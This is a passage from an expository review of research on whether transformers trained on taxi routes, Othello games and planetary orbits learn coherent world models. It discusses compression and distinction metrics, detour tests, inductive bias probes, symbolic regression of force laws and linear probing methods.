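The trained networks score almost the same on the older tests, shown in the first two columns. On the new metrics, the two networks trained on efficient routes fail badly. The random-walk network distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but half the time it also treats two histories that lead to the same state as different.

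Boundary length matters as much here as in the toy example. The random-walk network scored 100% on compression precision when Vafa and colleagues looked only one move ahead, but 50% when they used the full boundary. They also found that the shortest-paths network did worse at intersections with more two-way streets, though they don't explain why.

Compression precision is meaningless on its own. The Connect Four program that ignores the board would get a perfect score because it allows the same moves after every history, but its distinction recall would be 0. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that this problem can also occur in training. After 200 training steps on the random walks, a smaller network scored 0.40 on compression precision, although only 1.8% of its routes stayed on real streets.

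### Detours and the reconstructed map

To test whether the low scores had practical consequences, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's choice at each turn, with a fixed probability, with another legal turn and let the network continue from there. They always left a way to reach the destination within the limit of 100 moves.

With no detours, at least 96% of each network's routes were valid. When random detours replaced 1% of the turns, the shortest-paths network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. It fell to 8% when detours replaced 10% of the turns, or about four on a typical route, and to zero at 50%. The noisy-shortest-paths network did about as badly. The random-walk network handled detours far better, with 97% of its routes valid when half the turns were detours and 74% when three quarters were. That 74% fell to 51% when each detour was the legal turn the network ranked lowest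 instead of a random one.

A network trained only on shortest paths has no examples of a taxi leaving one, so every detour takes it outside its training data. As with extrapolation tests in general, it is unclear how much we can infer from a failure on detours about what the network has learned. But a program that worked from a street map wouldn't fail this way, since it could plan a new route from any corner.

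The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and used an algorithm to trace each one turn by turn. If a turn was legal, the algorithm drew the real street. If it was illegal, the algorithm added a new street in that direction, ending at whichever nearby intersection let the route continue longest. New streets could be at most half a mile long, and an intersection could have at most four streets leaving it, with no more than one in each direction. When no street would fit, the algorithm stopped tracing the route, which happened for 1,987 of the random-walk network's 6,400 routes.

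The resulting map of Manhattan is incoherent. Some streets leave an intersection toward the northwest but arrive at a point to the east, and others would need flyovers across several blocks. As a control, the researchers added a random wrong turn to a fifth of a set of correct routes, to match the network's failure rate. The map from these routes looked much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors can't explain the incoherence. The control doesn't rule out that a network could have a good map but sometimes lose track of its position on it. Its illegal turns would then come in runs and in particular situations, unlike the random ones in the control.

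### Othello networks that pass and fail

To check that their metrics would not fail every network, Vafa and colleagues also scored two networks that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained on Othello, a board game played with disks on an 8-by-8 grid. One had trained on games from championship tournaments and the other on synthetic games. The metrics apply directly to Othello because different openings can lead to the same board.

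| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic-games network passes, although the older tests had rated it about the same as the championship network. Detours confirmed the difference between the two. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's own moves, the synthetic-games network still completed 97% of its games legally, compared with 5% for the championship network.

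This fits the taxi results, where random walks also produced the best scores. Expert games and efficient routes visit only a small part of the possible states, and they rarely reach the same state in two very different ways. Random data covers many more of the possible states. The training sets also differed in size, so the taxi comparison alone can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

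The study also adapted the metrics to test eight language models of the time on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model judges further statements the same way after two equivalent sets of clues. The best of the eight scored 0.53.

### What counts as an allowed move

All three metrics depend on the cutoff for "allowed", and nothing in the theory fixes its value. Vafa and colleagues reran the taxi tests with other cutoffs. The random-walk network scored as follows (on a smaller sample, so the second row differs slightly from the main result):

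| Cutoff $\epsilon$ | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the network's map is incoherent at every cutoff, because no row is perfect. That's true, but how badly the map fails depends heavily on the cutoff. A reader who saw only the row for 0.0001 might well call the network mostly coherent. The ranking of the networks is more stable. At 0.0001, the shortest-paths network scored 0.36, 0.29 and 0.29.

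The cutoff also fails to separate illegal moves from unwise ones. A perfect imitator of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, and the metrics would count that turn as forbidden. This may explain some of the low distinction recall of the two shortest-path networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) raise the same problem for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, where training on strong games gives a network no way to tell an illegal move from a bad one.

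Their alternative uses no cutoff. An opponent plays only legal chess moves and tries to make the network reply with an illegal one. The most effective opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against a network trained on ten million random games, it forced an illegal move in 97% of games. An opponent that always played the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, the rule used for the harsher taxi detours, did so in 52%. All 24 of their networks made such errors.

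This method checks only for illegal moves. A network that only ever made one of the legal moves in each position would pass. Balogh and Jelasity accept this limit, partly because theoretical work has shown that no learner is guaranteed to recover the complete set of legal sequences from examples alone, even for simple automata.

The detour test doesn't need a cutoff either, since the researchers only check whether the finished route is legal. The shortest-paths and championship networks failed the tests without a cutoff too, so the cutoff alone can't explain their bad scores.

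### Rare errors and lost positions

The compression test is strict. If each of the 30 continuations has 50 moves, a pair of histories must pass 1,500 checks. A network with an independent 1 in 2,200 chance of failing each check would score about 0.5, so the random-walk network's result could come from very rare errors.

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) use a graded score instead. They gave the language model GPT-4o the moves of a chess game and had it write down the resulting board. Then they sampled random four-move sequences that were legal from the model's board and measured what share was also legal from the true board. The share was about 0.6 after five moves and about 0.015 in the longest games, which were cut off at 50 moves. They point out that such scores must shrink as the sequences get longer. If a share $p$ of moves is acceptable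 at each step, a share $p^k$ of $k$-step sequences is acceptable. A graded score at a stated length can at least distinguish a slightly wrong board from a useless one.

Beckmann and colleagues replied most directly to the taxi study by examining the activations of the same random-walk network. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection and used these averages to identify the taxi's position on new routes. For 99.6% of intersections, this worked at least 90% of the time. Their probes also identified where each legal turn would lead, with 89% accuracy at intersections not used to fit them. They then altered the activations to encode a different intersection next to the destination. The network chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none before the change.

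They conclude that the network has an accurate map but sometimes misidentifies its current position on it. The network represents some 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can exceed it, and the network then allows turns that would be legal at that other intersection. This happens mostly late in a route when the destination is still far away. Training routes almost never include this situation because they start a median of 9 moves from their destination, while the routes used to reconstruct the map start a median of 32 moves away. On test routes of this longer kind, states at least 60 moves into the route and at least 20 from the destination made up 5.4% of all states but accounted for 57% of the illegal exits.

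Of the 146 pairs of histories examined for the compression test, 94 failed. In every pair, the activations at the end of both histories encoded the correct shared intersection. A further experiment kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 for destinations 1 to 4 moves away and 0.17 for destinations more than 60 moves away. A test of whether the network recognizes the current intersection shouldn't depend this much on how far the taxi still has to go. The compression test seems to measure largely how well the network handles the long drive afterwards.

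Losing track of the current intersection probably explains only part of the network's errors. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on the harsher detour test rose from 63% to 72%. If losing track were the only problem, and the stronger signal had fully fixed it, both scores should have come close to 100%.

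The reply also fails for the other two networks. The same averaging method reliably identified only 13% of intersections in the shortest-paths network and 17% in the noisy one, so the evidence from inside these networks is consistent with their bad scores.

The original result still holds for the network's outputs. The random-walk network's routes don't fit any single street map, and someone who used them to chart an unknown city would draw streets that don't exist. The network's internal map is much better, but Beckmann and colleagues needed the taxi's true position at every step to find it, and nobody would have that for an uncharted city.

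More training seems to improve navigation more than compression. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes with random detours at three quarters of the turns. Another version, which also learned to predict its own next activations from the current ones and the next turn, scored 0.71 and completed 95% of the routes. The few false streets on its reconstructed map were mostly short. But when Beckmann and colleagues scored the released networks with the original test code, the compression scores were only 0.52 and 0.56, hardly better than the original network's 0.52.

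Teoh and colleagues trained another network with a method that predicts several tokens jointly. It scored only 0.32 on compression but still handled detours at 87%, slightly better than the ordinary transformer. So networks with better compression scores don't reliably handle detours better, at least among those trained on random walks.

### Worlds without a known list of states

Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their metrics is that they rely on finite automata. To use the metrics, a researcher must be able to produce two histories that lead to the same state and know which continuations are legal. This requires the city's street map, so researchers can't use the metrics to test a network's map of an unknown city.

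Some later methods have looser requirements. The adversarial chess test needs only a list of the legal moves after each history, and the rules behind that list can be more complicated than a finite automaton. Harang and colleagues still need rules that a computer can run, and they say less formal domains may not have such rules.

Chance is another difficulty, because in many systems the same action can have different results. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) extends the theorem to such systems, for an observer with limited memory and a limited number of steps. Two histories count as the same state if the probabilities of all future observations are the same after both, for every strategy within those limits. This definition doesn't depend on which moves are legal. Using it to grade a network would require estimating those probabilities from samples, which is harder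 than checking whether a street is on the map.

The original metrics suit planetary orbits poorly because positions and velocities vary continuously. Two simulated orbits practically never reach exactly the same state, and no next position is illegal in the way that a turn into a building is. In their later work on orbits, the researchers therefore fine-tuned the network on new tasks instead and examined how it generalized.

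## Whether a transformer trained on orbits generalizes by Newton's laws

Vafa (2025) explained in a thread announcing the orbit study that the team used new tasks because a world model applies to many tasks, unlike predictions, which apply to one.

In this section, the world model is the true state structure, written as a rule $\phi$ that maps a sequence of observations $x$ to the resulting state $\phi(x)$.

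### From the no-free-lunch theorem to a test

A few examples never determine the remaining cases by themselves. Suppose each of five positions on a line is labeled 0 or 1, and a learner sees the labels of positions 1, 2 and 3. There are four ways to label positions 4 and 5, and any guess gets one of the two labels right on average over those four. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that, averaged over every function that could have produced the data, no learning algorithm beats any other on unseen cases. An algorithm that does well on some functions must do badly on others, and the functions it tends to learn from limited data are its inductive bias.

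A world model also favors some functions over others. If the output depends only on the state, two sequences that lead to the same state must have the same output. Vafa and colleagues put these ideas together roughly as follows:

1. A network fine-tuned on a few examples has to extrapolate, and the examples don't determine how.
2. The functions it tends to learn show its inductive bias.
3. A world model allows only functions of the state.
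4. So a network that has learned the world model should tend to learn functions of the state.

The fourth step is the most questionable, because it assumes that fine-tuning uses what the network already represents. Vafa and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by treating a foundation model (a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to many tasks) as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset $D$ and returns a prediction function $\widehat{m}_D$. Under this definition, they are testing the network together with its fine-tuning procedure, and an algorithm that doesn't learn functions of the state hasn't learned the world model in their sense.

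They chose not to read the state from the network's activations because a probe may decode several rival versions of the state without showing which one the network uses. The result also depends on how the researcher writes the state down. For Othello, probes gave different results when researchers labeled each disk by color than when they labeled it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A test that only checks whether two states are the same doesn't depend on how the states are written.

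### Respecting and distinguishing states

The simplest version of the inductive bias probe uses the five-position line. Each sequence starts at position 1, the left end, and each token is a step right, a step left or a pause. Steps past either end are illegal. The researchers trained networks to predict the next token in random legal sequences of length 100.

They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 example sequences, each paired with the label of the position where it ended. They did this 100 times, with new labels and a fresh copy of the trained network each time. The probe takes pairs of new sequences, $x$ and $x'$, and compares the output for $x$ with the output for $x'$ in each of the 100 fine-tuned copies. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a position that the examples leave out has no single right label.

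The inductive bias toward respecting state, or R-IB, is how often two sequences that end in the same state get the same output:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\widehat{m}_D(x)=\widehat{m}_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

The inductive bias toward distinguishing state, or D-IB, is how often two sequences that end in different states get different outputs:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\big[\widehat{m}_D(x)=\widehat{m}_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

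For example, let sequence A be "right" and sequence B "right, right, left". Both end at position 2. Sequence C, "right, right", ends at position 3. With four fine-tuning datasets, the outputs might look like this:

| Dataset | Label of position 2 | Label of position 3 | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
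| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B agree in three of the four datasets, so their R-IB is 0.75, where a perfect learner would score 1. A and C differ in only one dataset, so their D-IB is 0.25. A perfect learner would score 0.5, because random labels for two positions agree half the time. The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect. If 0 is the score for coin-flipping on R-IB and for a constant output on D-IB, both scores in the example become 0.5.

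As with compression and distinction, the two measures are useful only together. A network that always outputs 1 scores perfectly on respecting state, even though it doesn't distinguish between any states.

### Comparing the network with an oracle

Orbits need a more general version, because their states and outputs are continuous. Vafa and colleagues replace "the same output" with a measure of how well one output predicts another, which they call extrapolative predictability:

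$$\widehat{I}(x_i,x_j) = -\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\ell\big(h(\widehat{m}_D(x_i)),\ \widehat{m}_D(x_j)\big)\Big]$$

$\ell$ measures the error, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of allowed ways to convert one output into the other, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the fine-tuning datasets. In the orbit study, $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the function that leaves the output unchanged, and $\ell$ is the squared difference. The formula reduces to the average squared difference between the two outputs, with a minus sign so that higher values mean one output is more predictable from the other.

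Some differences between outputs are to be expected, and the researchers need to know how large they should be. They get this from an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state instead of the sequence of positions. They fit the oracle to the same datasets and calculate its extrapolative predictability $I^*(x_i,x_j)$ for the same pairs of inputs. Then they group the pairs by the oracle's value and average the network's value within each group:

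$$\text{IB}(\underline{s},\overline{s}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{I}(x_i,x_j)\ \big|\ \underline{s}\le I^*(x_i,x_j)\le\overline{s}\big]$$

If a network extrapolates like the oracle, its values plotted against the oracle's fall on the 45-degree line. When two planets have nearly the same state, the oracle's outputs for them are close on every dataset. If the network's outputs for them are far apart, it has treated similar states as different. If the network's outputs are close for two planets whose oracle outputs are far apart, it has merged different states. R-IB and D-IB are special cases of this comparison, for a finite set of states and outputs of 0 or 1.

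### Training and accuracy

Each of the 10 million simulated solar systems has a sun and one to ten planets. The researchers matched the shapes of the orbits to those of known planets around other stars and chose semi-major axes between 0.3 and 42 astronomical units. They calculated each planet's position at a given time by solving Kepler's equation, which follows from Newton's laws and locates the planet on its ellipse without simulating its motion step by step.

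Each sequence holds 1,000 observations, taken either a week or six months apart, and a token at the start indicates the interval. For a planet like Earth, six months is half an orbit, far too long for the simple Newtonian step. But most of the simulated planets are much farther out and cover only a small part of their orbit in that time.

The researchers trained the transformer, which has 109 million weights, for 25 passes through a training set of 20 billion tokens. Predicting each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins worked better than predicting it as a continuous number.

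On new solar systems the network's $R^2$ was above 0.9999, which means that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. Vafa and colleagues compared its mean squared error with two simple baselines:

| Method | Error 1 step ahead | Error 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average position on the orbit | $7.5\times10^{-2}$ | $1.4\times10^{-1}$ |
| Most recent position | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | $4.0\times10^{-2}$ |
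| Transformer | $1.9\times10^{-8}$ | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ |

Because these errors are squared, the transformer's typical error is about 80 times smaller than the better baseline's at one step and about 30 times smaller at 100 steps. The transformer's 100-step figure is very uncertain, at plus or minus $3.4\times10^{-5}$. The table shows that the network learned how planets move, but it doesn't compare the network with a program that fits ellipses, because neither baseline uses any astronomy.

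### Linear functions of the state

The first test of the network's inductive bias used 100 small datasets. For each one, the researchers picked 100 sequences, took one moment from each, and calculated an output from the state at that moment. The output was a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state (two masses, and two coordinates each for relative position and velocity). They tried 50 random sets of weights and kept the one whose outputs best reflected how close together or far apart the states were. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' outputs on 2,000 held-out inputs with the oracle's. Two oracles, a linear function of the state and a tiny neural network, gave similar results.

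The network's values were far from the 45-degree line. The network often gave similar outputs for planets in very different states and different outputs for planets in nearly the same state.

The state includes the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from its path, but that probably did little harm in this test. If the researchers kept the simulation's units, a planet's mass was at most 0.001, while its distance from the sun could exceed 40. The mass would then hardly affect a weighted sum, and most of the output would come from the planet's position, which the network receives as input.

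The failure may be more basic than a lack of Newtonian mechanics. Even a network that predicted by fitting ellipses would have the planet's position, and it could work out the velocity from the ellipse and the rate at which the planet sweeps out area. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to sorting positions into bins, which turns two neighboring positions into separate tokens that the network may represent very differently.

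### Force arrows for the solar system

Force is a more direct test of Newton's mechanics than these weighted sums. The researchers fine-tuned the network to output the force vector on each of the eight planets of our solar system. They supplied the true vector at 1% of the points on each orbit, or about ten points per planet for a sequence of 1,000. They tried several training settings and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out points.

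Many of the network's arrows pointed in the wrong direction or had the wrong length, although the same network had predicted the planets' positions very accurately.

For comparison, the oracle predicted the new point's arrow from the two labeled points whose true states were closest to it, and its predictions were good. The oracle doesn't contain Newton's law or any other formula, so a learner that correctly identified which states are similar could pass the test without any physics.

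The task is also easier than it sounds, because most planets stay at nearly the same distance from the sun. If the longest arrow on each orbit is scaled to length 1, the earth's shortest arrow is about 0.93. Mercury has the most elongated orbit of the eight planets, and its shortest arrow is about 0.43. For most of the planets, a network that always drew an arrow of length 1 toward the sun would be nearly right. The network's failure is therefore evidence that it had no usable notion of a pull toward the sun, but the test shows little about whether it had learned that the pull weakens with the square of the distance.

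### Five formulas from one network

The larger test used only the size of the force, in 10,000 one-planet systems. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 9,000 of them, plus two labeled moments from each of the other 1,000. They then tested it on the 5,000 moments from those 1,000 systems whose states were most similar to the fine-tuning data, so that it wouldn't have to extrapolate far.

They then used symbolic regression to look for a formula for the network's predicted forces in terms of the true masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the true distance $r$. The software, PySR, could combine these variables using addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses, in formulas of size up to 20. It ignored errors below $10^{-8}$ and otherwise penalized the absolute error. The researchers ran the search three times and kept the best-scoring formula. They repeated this procedure on five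 random samples, which they call "galaxies", of 1,000 predictions each.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| 1 | $\dfrac{1.45+\sin\big(1/\sin(r-0.24)\big)}{m_2+1/r}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

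None of the five formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. When the researchers applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law for all five samples. So with these settings, the software could find the law when the predictions followed it.

The five formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples come from the same test systems and the same fine-tuned network, which computes one function. If that function has no short formula in terms of masses and distance, the search will return whichever expression fits each sample best, and small differences between samples can change which expression that is.

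The error measure used in fine-tuning may also have made the network's predictions worse. Across the simulated systems, the force varies by a factor of more than a billion, mainly because the planets' masses and distances vary so much. With such a range, nearly all of the squared error that fine-tuning minimized comes from heavy planets close to their suns, so better predictions for the other planets would barely reduce it. The oracle didn't have this problem, because it takes its predictions from similar labeled cases and doesn't minimize an overall error.

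### Whether two labeled points settle the planet's mass

The two labeled moments are meant to make up for the planet's unknown mass. In one of the study's systems, the sun is at the origin and a planet at $(-26.06, -7.01)$ feels a force of $2.908\times10^{-5}$. Its squared distance from the sun is 728.3. Later the planet is at $(-20.28, -15.66)$, where the squared distance is 656.5. The masses haven't changed, so the force there must be

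$$2.908\times10^{-5}\times\frac{728.3}{656.5} \approx 3.23\times10^{-5}$$

The labels therefore make the problem solvable, but they don't make the comparison with the oracle fair. The network's input is only the planet's path. The labels are fine-tuning targets, so they help only if training on them changes the network's weights in the right way. In effect, the network has to memorize a separate scale for each of the 1,000 test planets, from two examples each among millions of labels from other systems, and then apply that scale along the rest of the orbit. A network could have learned Newton's law and still be bad at this kind of memorization. The oracle didn't need to memorize the scales because its input included both masses as part of the true state.

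The variant with two bodies of comparable mass answers the objection better, since the paths contain information about the masses. The researchers trained a new transformer on 10 million such pairs, with each mass between 0.0001 and 0.01 times the sun's. They also made the probe easier. They fine-tuned the network on two labeled points from each sequence and tested it on the rest of the same sequences. Its values were still far from the 45-degree line, and symbolic regression on its predicted forces gave

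$$F \propto m_1\cdot\frac{1}{e^{r}}$$

The force given by this formula at least weakens with distance, but far too quickly. From 10 to 20 astronomical units, Newton's force falls to a quarter of its value, while this one falls to less than a twenty-thousandth. The formula also leaves out the second mass.

Even here, the data may contain less information about the masses than they seem to, because bodies this light pull on each other weakly. A typical pair 20 astronomical units apart would take about 900 years to complete an orbit. If the researchers kept the original time steps, half of the sequences were weekly observations covering less than 20 years, during which such a pair moves along almost straight lines. The sequences with six-month steps cover much more of the orbit, so limited information about the masses may explain some of the error but can't fully explain the result.

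### Grouping states by their legal next moves

The line and Othello let the researchers look for the same failure in systems with a finite number of states. They tested transformers and four kinds of network that read a sequence one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time. On Othello, the figure was over 99%. These are the scores after training, with 1 as perfect:

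| Network | Line R-IB | Line D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as positions were added. The transformer consistently scored lower than the other models. On Othello, training on games didn't help the transformer by these measures. An untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same small datasets scored 0.71 on R-IB and 0.84 on D-IB.

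The scores also depend on the size of the fine-tuning datasets, so no single pair of scores is a fixed property of the network. With 10 examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

An Othello network did very well on the earlier tests of compression and distinction, although it was a different network, trained by another group. A network can track the board well enough to play legally after any opening and still not use the board as the basis for a new task.

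Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together states that allow the same next moves. They fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board and found that when the predicted board was wrong, it often still had exactly the right legal moves. They also calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal next moves, where the transformer scored 0.46, and pairs with different legal next moves, where it scored 0.63. The other four networks showed the same pattern.

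The line gave similar results, with 0.63 and 0.71 for the transformer, but this evidence is weaker. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves but are also next to each other, so a network that fails to distinguish nearby positions for any reason would produce the same gap.

This grouping makes sense for a network trained on next tokens, because two boards with the same legal moves have the same correct answer on a test of legality. It matters more if it affects other tasks, so the researchers fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about the board, such as which player has more disks. Networks with better inductive bias scores tended to do better, but the correlation between score and accuracy ranged from 0.48 for the question about disks to 0.96 for a question about the edges of the board, and the study compared only five kinds of network. Despite its poor inductive bias, the transformer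 reached 96% accuracy on which player has more disks, compared with 75% without training on games.

### The test on language models

In 2025 the researchers tested whether models trained on physics textbooks would do better, using three of the leading language models of the time: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin and gave the magnitude of the force at ten of them, labeled only as an "outcome". The model had to predict the outcomes for the other 440.

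Most of the answers were poor. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas than it had for the orbit transformer, and none of the three formulas contained the distance. The test used only five solar systems, so each mass took only five values. A formula that depended only on one mass could therefore fit much of the difference between systems while ignoring the orbits, which makes the formulas weak evidence about how the models reached their answers.

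These models had learned Newton's law in some form, since they could state it when asked. They failed to recognize that the law applied to unlabeled numbers, or to carry out the calculation 440 times without a mistake. A person shown ten small numbers called "outcomes" might also fail, though the calculation above takes little work after the first guess.

Newer models have replaced all three, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on the models of 2026. Researchers have turned to broader tests of whether language models can find laws, such as *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), in which the model chooses experiments in a simulated world and submits a law as a program with an explanation. In the benchmark's gravity world, one model submitted a force that falls off as $1/r$, the form gravity naturally takes in two dimensions. *DiscoverPhysics* is a much easier task than filling in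 unexplained numbers, because the model can collect more data and is told to look for a law, so a good score wouldn't overturn the 2025 result.

In an informal trial described in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 simulated observations of a sun, a Mars-like planet and a pole star, presented as readings from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes the model had tried combinations of circles, including one equivalent to planets circling the sun, but it hadn't reached ellipses. When Panchekha described the correct answer, the model responded that the data supported it well. This was a single attempt with one model, and Panchekha acknowledges that he may have made the problem too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere.

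### What the result is evidence for

The orbit study gives strong evidence that this transformer, after fine-tuning on these datasets, didn't generalize as a function of the Newtonian state and that its predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law. The evidence is strong because the network failed several different tests, including the variant in which the paths contain information about both masses.

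The main experiment used one fairly small transformer trained only on coordinates. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked whether foundation models have made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether they are capable of it. The orbit experiment can't fully answer even the first question, since training the same kind of network differently might give a different result. Some readers have drawn a much larger conclusion. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* says in its title that AI models aren't ready to make scientific discoveries, and describes the missing laws as potentially powerful evidence against the idea that today's models can understand the world.

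The study also doesn't establish what the network represented before fine-tuning. Even if the frozen network computed every planet's velocity and its acceleration toward the sun, fine-tuning might find a shortcut that ignores both. The fine-tuned network would then fail the force tests even though the original network had represented what it needed. This possibility matters to someone who wants to inspect the network and extract the law, but not to someone who wants to adapt it to new problems, because the adapted network gives wrong forces either way. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning did cause the failure in this way, and that it destroyed the evidence it was supposed to measure.

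## Whether physical quantities can be read from a network's activations

To test whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence, researchers have to examine the orbit network before fine-tuning. They can use a linear probe to check whether the force on a planet is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the frozen network's activations gives the force's value. But a good score can come from computation in the network, computation in the probe, or the input itself, and researchers need further tests to find out which.

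### How much of the work the probe does

Suppose a network's activations contain a planet's coordinates $x$ and $y$, measured from the sun, and nothing else. A linear probe can't get the strength of gravity from them. It outputs $w_1x+w_2y+b$, so its outputs at the opposite points $(x,y)$ and $(-x,-y)$ always average to $b$, no matter how far the planet is from the sun. A stronger probe, such as a small neural network, can square the coordinates, add them and calculate $1/r^2$. That probe's success would show only that the original network had kept the coordinates it received.

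Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test whether a probe's accuracy comes from memorizing labels. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorized them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

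| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have earned most of its score by memorizing words. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy hardly changed.

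Control tasks can overestimate how much a probe is able to learn by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels, although other tests indicated that it could learn little. A network's activations may make each word easy to identify, which would help any probe with the control task.

For a continuous quantity, researchers can shuffle the true values among the inputs. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, reports the share of the control error that the probe removes:

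$$\text{PER} = 1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better on the real values than on shuffled ones scores 0. This control would be less informative for simulated orbits than for words. Words recur in the test data, so a probe benefits from memorizing them, but a planet practically never returns to exactly the same state. A probe trained on shuffled forces can therefore do little better than predict the average, however powerful it is.

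Two other comparisons are more useful for physics. One is to fit the same kind of linear map to the network's raw inputs. If that works equally well, the network has not made the physical quantity easier to read. The other is to probe an untrained network, because even random weights combine the inputs in many nonlinear ways, some of which may happen to help a linear probe.

### One fixed map for a frozen network

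Internò and colleagues call their method the Non-Invasive Physical Probe, or PhyIP. It has three steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and record its activations $\mathbf{h}(t)$ at one layer.
2. Fit a single linear map from these activations to the physical quantity $s$ at the next time step, $\hat{s}(t+1)=W\mathbf{h}(t)+b$. Test it out-of-distribution, on simulations whose conditions lie outside the training range.
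3. Run symbolic regression on the probe's outputs, using the true physical variables as inputs, and test the resulting formula out-of-distribution as well.

The probe's map from activations to a physical quantity has to be the same at every time step. If the map could change as a planet moved, it could be fitted separately to each part of the orbit, and the probe could compute some of the physics instead of reading it from the network.

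Internò and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on the probe's error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|W^*\mathbf{h}_t-\Delta s|^2\big]\ \le\ C_1\,\epsilon + C_2\,K_\Phi^2\,\text{Var}(x) + O(\Delta t^4)$$

$W^*$ is a fixed linear map, $\Delta s$ is the change in the quantity over one step, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first term contains $\epsilon$, the network's error in predicting the next state. The second contains $\text{Var}(x)$, the spread of the states, and the curvature $K_\Phi$, which measures how much the quantity's sensitivity to the state varies across states. The last term comes from treating the motion during a time step $\Delta t$ as a straight line, and it shrinks quickly as the steps get shorter.

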